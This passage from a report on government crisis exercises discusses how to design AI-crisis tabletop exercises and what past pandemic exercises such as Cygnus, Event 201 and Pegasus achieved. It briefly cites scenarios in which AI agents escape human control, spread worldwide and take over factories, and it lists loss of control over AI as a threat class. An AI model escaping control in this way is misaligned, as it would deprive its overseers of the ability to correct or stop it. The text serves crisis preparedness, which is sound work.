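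In either case, someone should play the developer. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a 'catastrophic' event insiders call inevitable* (2026) cites an Axios report that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are practising, without governments, for a public and political backlash after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. Ministers who have never practised with a developer would first meet these well-prepared executives in a real crisis. But a serving executive who took part in the exercise would learn how the cabinet might treat the company, and ministers might hold back. A former employee of an AI company could play the part more safely, using a private fact sheet and revealing certain facts only when asked directly.

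An AI crisis also lacks anything as clear as a case count. The Munich exercise opened with one, so its players had no reason to argue about whether there was an outbreak. The Paris Peace Forum (2026), which organises meetings on global governance, says the biggest gap in dealing with AI-enabled cyberattacks is evidence of actual misuse, because each party sees only part of the attack. It recommends assuming that attackers use AI and asking how much the AI adds. Ministers would therefore learn very little from an inject that only reveals the use of AI. It would be much more realistic to give them two incomplete, conflicting counts, one from the national cyber agency and one from the developer.

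The scenario must also move faster. The first two moves in Munich were four weeks apart. Smith and colleagues allowed a week, during which AI agents spread through computer systems worldwide and took over factories. Cyberattacks can spread within hours, and a cabinet that always gets a week between meetings never has to decide whether to act overnight. Gaps of 12 to 48 hours would suit a cyberattack better. A scenario about an AI-made pandemic can keep the disease's slower pace while requiring faster decisions about the AI model.

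### Forcing a decision

Players can have a good discussion without deciding anything. Smith and colleagues' scenario shows how to prevent this. In the first move, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players said that if China had done it, they would have to treat it as an act of war and prepare to confront China elsewhere. If an AI agent had escaped human control, they would need China's rapid cooperation to stop it spreading. They saw these responses as incompatible, so they could not combine them.

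The same players also listed measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. Such a list is useful for planning, but in a short exercise it makes it easy for ministers to avoid the difficult choice. The facilitator should approve those measures immediately and then ask ministers to make that choice. Waiting should count as a decision and have consequences in the next move.

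The size of the group limits how much it can decide. In Berlin, most discussions lasted up to 30 minutes, and each contribution could last two minutes. If every speaker used the full two minutes, 15 of the 28 participants could speak. That is acceptable for an exchange of views among ministers, but a cabinet that has to reach a decision should be smaller.

### Recording what happened

The Berlin organisers had a good way to find out what ministers thought. Before each discussion, participants answered a multiple-choice question anonymously on a handheld device, and the totals appeared on a screen. A minister could disagree with their government's position without embarrassment. A second vote after the discussion would have shown whether anyone had changed their mind. Organisers could publish both totals without revealing how any individual voted.

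RAND's notetakers record the issues that players' decisions depend on and any capabilities or plans the players ask for or seem to need. At the end, the facilitator asks players to reassess their first choices. In an AI crisis exercise, notetakers should also record what players asked the developer and who they thought had the legal power to act. Those details can reveal gaps that the players have not noticed.

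The German ministry reported the main outcomes in the ministers' Berlin Declaration and published the films, agenda and sample questions for others to reuse. Organisers of an AI exercise should publish their materials too. If a second cabinet plays the same scenario and its members divide in the same way, the division is less likely to be due to who took part.

### A worked example

All facts and figures in this illustrative exercise are invented. Twelve people play for two hours, in three moves of 40 minutes. Each person has about three minutes per move, or slightly less after the briefing and votes, so there is time for one or two real decisions.

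Eleven of the twelve players form the cabinet of their own country, and each has a vote. They are the prime minister, the ministers for finance, the interior, foreign affairs, defence, health, energy, justice and digital affairs, the central bank governor and the head of the national cyber agency. The twelfth plays the chief executive of a national AI company that is 30% state-owned. A facilitator acts as cabinet secretary. In each move, the cabinet votes secretly before and after the discussion. If no option gets a majority, the prime minister decides.

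The first move begins at 7 a.m. on a Tuesday. Overnight, attackers have locked the computers of nine hospitals and a payments company. The cyber agency has counted 31 serious attacks in two days, compared with four in a normal week. It suspects that the AI company's model helped with most of them, but has proof for only six. The AI company's chief executive says its public figures show no unusual misuse. According to the private fact sheet, staff flagged 400 suspicious accounts on Sunday, and the chief executive must admit this if anyone asks about internal warnings.

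The cabinet must decide whether to declare a national crisis. A declaration would let it demand the company's records and call in private security experts, but the news could cause people to withdraw their money from banks. Waiting until evening counts as a "no". The notetaker records both votes, how long the decision took and whether anyone discovered the 400 accounts. Each voter also writes down one fact that would have changed their vote. Officials can use the 11 answers to draft an escalation threshold.

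The second move is set at 7 p.m. the same day, when there have been 90 attacks. If the cabinet declared a crisis, it now has records that link the model to 60 of them. If it did not, it still lacks those records, and a newspaper has published the company's internal warning from Sunday. The company has closed the suspicious accounts, but attackers keep opening new ones.

The cabinet must decide whether to suspend the model for everyone, restrict it to verified customers or leave it running with better filters. Suspension would stop the misuse tonight, but 140 hospitals depend on the model, and the cyber agency needs it to find weaknesses before the attackers do. Suspension would also destroy much of the value of the state's share. Restricting access would take 36 hours. The notetaker records the votes and the reasons given for them, and each player writes down who they think has the legal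 power to sign the order. Government lawyers check those answers after the exercise.

The third move begins at 9 a.m. on Thursday. A foreign developer has released an open-weight model that is as capable as the national model and has few safeguards, and people have downloaded it 60,000 times. If the cabinet suspended or restricted the national model, the attackers have switched to the new one. Otherwise, they are using both. The attacks have reached four neighbouring countries and a rival power, which offers to exchange information.

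This time the cabinet must make two decisions. It first chooses whether to share technical details of the attacks with three close allies or with every affected country, including the rival. Wider sharing would help more victims defend themselves, but would also show the rival where the country is weak. The cabinet then decides whether to send its only repair teams to the hospitals, the payment system or the electricity grid for the next 24 hours. The notetaker records the votes and any information ministers wanted but could not get. In the last five minutes, the players vote again on whether they should have declared a crisis on Tuesday morning. Each player then writes down one thing the government should fix before a real crisis, who should fix it and by when.

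## How to tell whether an exercise did any good

The players' list of repairs does little good unless someone carries them out. Organisers can still claim success because participants say they learned something, but this is the weakest evidence. Finding gaps in the government's plans is stronger evidence, and it is stronger still if the government then repairs them. The strongest evidence would be that people handled a real crisis better because they had practised. Evaluators of training use a similar scale, the Kirkpatrick model, which runs from participants' reactions through learning and behaviour to results.

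### What studies of exercises have found

Most of the published evidence on whether exercises work is weak. For *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) searched four databases for evidence on how to design and evaluate exercises, and found only 15 relevant studies. Ten of these evaluated a single exercise, usually from participants' questionnaires and the organisers' reflections. Only six gave enough detail to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. Chambers and colleagues describe research on how exercises affect real emergencies as underdeveloped.

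Exercises do find gaps, but outsiders often cannot learn what those gaps were. WHO supported 117 exercises between 2016 and 2019, but Copper, Mayigane and colleagues could obtain only 56 of the reports, mostly on tabletop exercises, for *Simulation exercises and after action reviews* (2020). They also write that exercises held after COVID-19 began helped countries to detect cases early and expand testing. But they work for WHO, which promotes such exercises, and they do not compare these countries with ones that held none.

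The best study of a real crisis is about the Manchester Arena bombing of 22 May 2017, which killed 22 people and left 116 needing medical treatment. Two months earlier, the region's health services had held two mass-casualty exercises. Exercise Elsa was a one-day tabletop for 108 people, mostly commanders. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, staff worked in real time to distribute 187 simulated casualties among hospitals and plan their care.

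Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in 2017, nearly all of them in Manchester, and interviewed 21. The 36 who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared by their training than the 50 who had not. But both groups rated their performance about equally, and about nine in ten people in each said their role had been clear. The exercises may still have helped, because people who had practised guided colleagues who had not, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

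The interviews produced more specific examples. That night, managers used a new plan for distributing casualties because Socrates had given them confidence in it. One interviewee had learned to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries. The evidence consists of volunteers' own accounts, and the study did not compare what happened to patients, so Skryabina and colleagues overstate their results when they call them strong objective evidence that exercises improved the response.

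The results are less encouraging for tabletops. Of the 28 respondents who had taken part in Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their ability to respond. Only five of the 13 from Elsa said the same, and three of those five had also been in Socrates. These numbers are small, but they suggest that officials should try to carry out what ministers decide in a tabletop. If a cabinet agrees to suspend an AI model, for instance, its officials could draft the order, find the right person at the company and time how long this takes.

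### Event 201 and the response to COVID-19

Event 201 is not an ideal test of whether exercises work, even though a real coronavirus pandemic began within months. According to Diplomatic Courier's *A Global Health Crisis in Four Parts*, the exercise's board of 15 leaders discussed medical countermeasures, trade and travel, finance, and communication. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners published their seven recommendations only in mid-January 2020, three months after the exercise. That left about two weeks before WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, too little time for any government to build up a stockpile.

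Governments' actions in 2020 matched some of the advice and contradicted the rest. The organisers had asked for more public money to develop and manufacture vaccines, and governments spent heavily on both. The exercise deserves little credit for that, because any government facing COVID-19 would have wanted a vaccine. The organisers had also asked for larger international stockpiles, but many governments restricted exports of medical supplies instead.

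An evaluator should ask whether an exercise's advice was good before counting how many recommendations governments followed. The advice on travel shows this best. Event 201's organisers wanted countries to keep travel and trade going during a severe pandemic, but governments closed their borders. The exercise was about limiting economic damage, so its players had good reason to favour open borders. However, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) credits Taiwan's early travel restrictions and rapid identification of infections with limiting the spread there. Taiwan might therefore have done worse by following the advice.

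### Cygnus and its unfinished repairs

The British exercise Cygnus is a fairer test, because the government was examining its own plans and had three years to improve them. In October 2016, more than 950 people worked for three days on a fictional influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. They came from central government, the devolved nations, the health service, local emergency partnerships and prisons. The exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre. It produced 22 detailed lessons and the conclusion that the UK's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic.

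Ministers met in February 2017 to discuss pandemic influenza and ordered a programme of work, but according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, nobody at the meeting mentioned that conclusion. Their committee never met again. The board of officials in charge of the work did not meet for a year from November 2018, while the government was moving staff to prepare for leaving the EU without a deal. In June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete.

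Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him. An exercise can thus do harm if ministers assume that because a committee exists, the problems it was set up to fix have been fixed. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, the Inquiry's second report found that the widespread belief in Britain's readiness had made the slow response of early 2020 worse.

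Acting on all 22 lessons would still have left a serious gap. Cygnus began in the seventh week of its pandemic, so ministers never practised stopping the disease at the start. No British exercise before COVID-19 tried out mass testing, compulsory distancing or lockdowns, which were among the measures ministers then had to improvise. The Inquiry's second report cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave.

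A smaller exercise earlier in 2016, called Alice, had come closer to COVID-19 because it concerned MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus. It led to recommendations to plan for quarantine and study South Korea's experience. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone and completed neither of these two. The Inquiry concludes that the UK would have been far better prepared for COVID-19 if it had acted on its past exercises. That is plausible, but no one can measure how many lives this would have saved.

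### What Pegasus has changed so far

Exercise Pegasus, held in autumn 2025, avoided some of these faults. It involved every government department and thousands of participants, and NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* classes it as a national exercise with ministers taking part. It had separate days for the emergence, containment and mitigation of an outbreak, so the government practised the early decisions that Cygnus had left out.

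The UK government used early findings from Pegasus in its *Pandemic preparedness strategy* of March 2026, which replaced the influenza strategy of 2011. The new measures include better disease surveillance and the ability to extend testing to the whole population, according to Healthcare Management's *Government publishes £1bn Pandemic Strategy*. But the strategy draws on the Inquiry and on COVID-19 too, so it is hard to tell which changes came from the exercise. The strategy is also only a plan, so it doesn't show whether the government has made the changes.

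The government had still not published the full results of Pegasus in early December 2026. The Inquiry had recommended that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise, and within six months an action plan that names who will do what. Live participation in Pegasus ended on 5 November 2025, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025). According to a Lords debate on Parallel Parliament (2026), the government planned a further phase on recovery for the summer and promised its report for winter 2026. The government could argue that the three months start only after that last phase, but it will still have taken more than a year to publish the detailed findings from autumn 2025.

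Follow-up is easier to check now than it was after Cygnus. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public dashboard on the government's progress on the Inquiry's recommendations.

### The trouble with one vivid scenario

Britain practised for an influenza pandemic, which topped its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but then faced a coronavirus. Its preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease before they had symptoms, or without ever having any. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) warn that governments could make the same mistake with AI. They argue that even the most probable scenario is unlikely to happen as written, and that preparations for one scenario rarely suit another.

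Enteroviruses may be becoming the usual choice for pandemic exercises. Catastrophic Contagion, the Munich exercise and Pegasus all used one. The ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) says that the lessons of Pegasus will apply to a range of diseases, but an exercise with only one disease cannot show that.

Mengesha and colleagues propose capability-based planning, which the US and UK already use for other emergencies. A government works out what it must be able to do in many different crises, instead of preparing for the most likely one. Planners start with a library of scenarios covering four threats: AI-bio, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. For each threat, they choose three features that each have two possible values, then look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For AI-bio, the features are whether anyone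 intends the harm, whether the user has authority to use the AI, and whether few or many people have access to it. This keeps one kind of threat from dominating the library, as terrorism did in an older American set, where it was involved in 12 of 15 scenarios.

The planners then rate each government capability, such as containing an AI model already in use, against every scenario. They ask whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could deploy it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects from one to three.

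Finally, the government chooses a rule for setting priorities. Under a "no-regret" rule, it calculates the share of scenarios in which a capability is needed, at least partly effective and free of severe side effects. Under a stricter rule, it counts only those in which the capability would change the course of the crisis.

In the pilot, the team itself rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. But under the stricter rule, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a model in use came first with 32%. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 at once, so a government with only half the capabilities might achieve little.

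The pilot shows that a small team can apply the method, but its rankings deserve little weight. Coordination unsurprisingly ranked high, since almost every crisis requires it. A different team might have chosen other scenarios and given other scores, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are partly guesswork. Their method also does not measure what a particular government can do or specify when it should act.

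The British experience offers some support for building general capabilities. Two former ministers told the Inquiry that preparing to leave the EU without a deal had helped against COVID-19. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy, and it knew more about medical supply chains. Both men had an interest in defending that work, which had also delayed fixing the problems found in Exercise Cygnus.

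A single exercise can test the assumptions behind the ratings. A planner may assume that a government can contain a model within a day, but a cabinet that tries to order this may discover that nobody knows who can sign the order. The dispute over the crisis threshold in RAND Europe's exercises also arose because officials had to make a decision. Organisers could choose a different scenario from the library each year and test the same few capabilities each time. They could also end each exercise by changing one important fact and asking which decisions would change. British officials rarely asked such "what if" questions, according to the Inquiry.

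### Publicity, secrecy and suspicion

An exercise also affects people who were not in the room, so organisers should plan its publicity as carefully as its scenario. In December 2022, a Facebook post used photographs and video from Catastrophic Contagion to claim that the organisers had planned another pandemic. Loka (2023), writing for Logically Facts, and other fact-checkers found the claim false. Event 201 had attracted the same accusation, partly because it featured a fictional coronavirus shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic.

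The Center's communications director, Cagla Giray, told Loka that the outbreak in the 2022 scenario was "in no way predictive". She described the pathogen as a teaching device to help participants face the policy dilemmas of a large emergency. But the disease's full name ended in "2025", which made the scenario easy to mistake for a forecast. Organisers can avoid this by numbering the days of a scenario and leaving out the year.

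Publishing less does not prevent suspicion either. The G7 has released few details of its AI exercises, but Terrell still suggested that elites were using a series of cryptocurrency thefts to extend their control.

Secrecy also keeps lessons from people who need them. The Local Government Association, which represents English councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another body went to court in 2020, and did not hear of Exercise Alice until 2022. Its chief executive told the Inquiry that knowing about the potential importance of quarantine would have changed local planning. The Inquiry also suspects that wider publication would have put pressure on the government to act.

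Keeping the discussion itself private makes sense because ministers on camera are likely to defend their government's record, and a detailed account of weaknesses could help an attacker. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) predicts that the public will respond to honesty about threats with trust rather than alarm, but it does not claim that ministers would speak as frankly in public as in private.

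Organisers can get most of the benefits of both approaches by keeping the discussion private and publishing nearly everything else. The UK government announced the dates and purpose of Pegasus beforehand and promised to publish the findings (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Organisers of an AI exercise could do the same and later publish their list of repairs, without the technical details that an attacker could use.

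### Signs that an exercise has failed

- Someone could have written the recommendations before the exercise. Organisers can check this by sealing a list of the lessons they expect and comparing it with the final report.
- The repairs have no named owner or deadline.
- The people who would have to carry out the plan have not seen the findings.
- Ministers cite the exercise, or the committee it led to, as proof that the country is ready.
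- Nobody repeats the exercise to find out whether the repairs work.
- The next exercise finds the same gaps. In Britain, problems with testing, isolation and border controls kept reappearing in exercises between 2003 and 2016.
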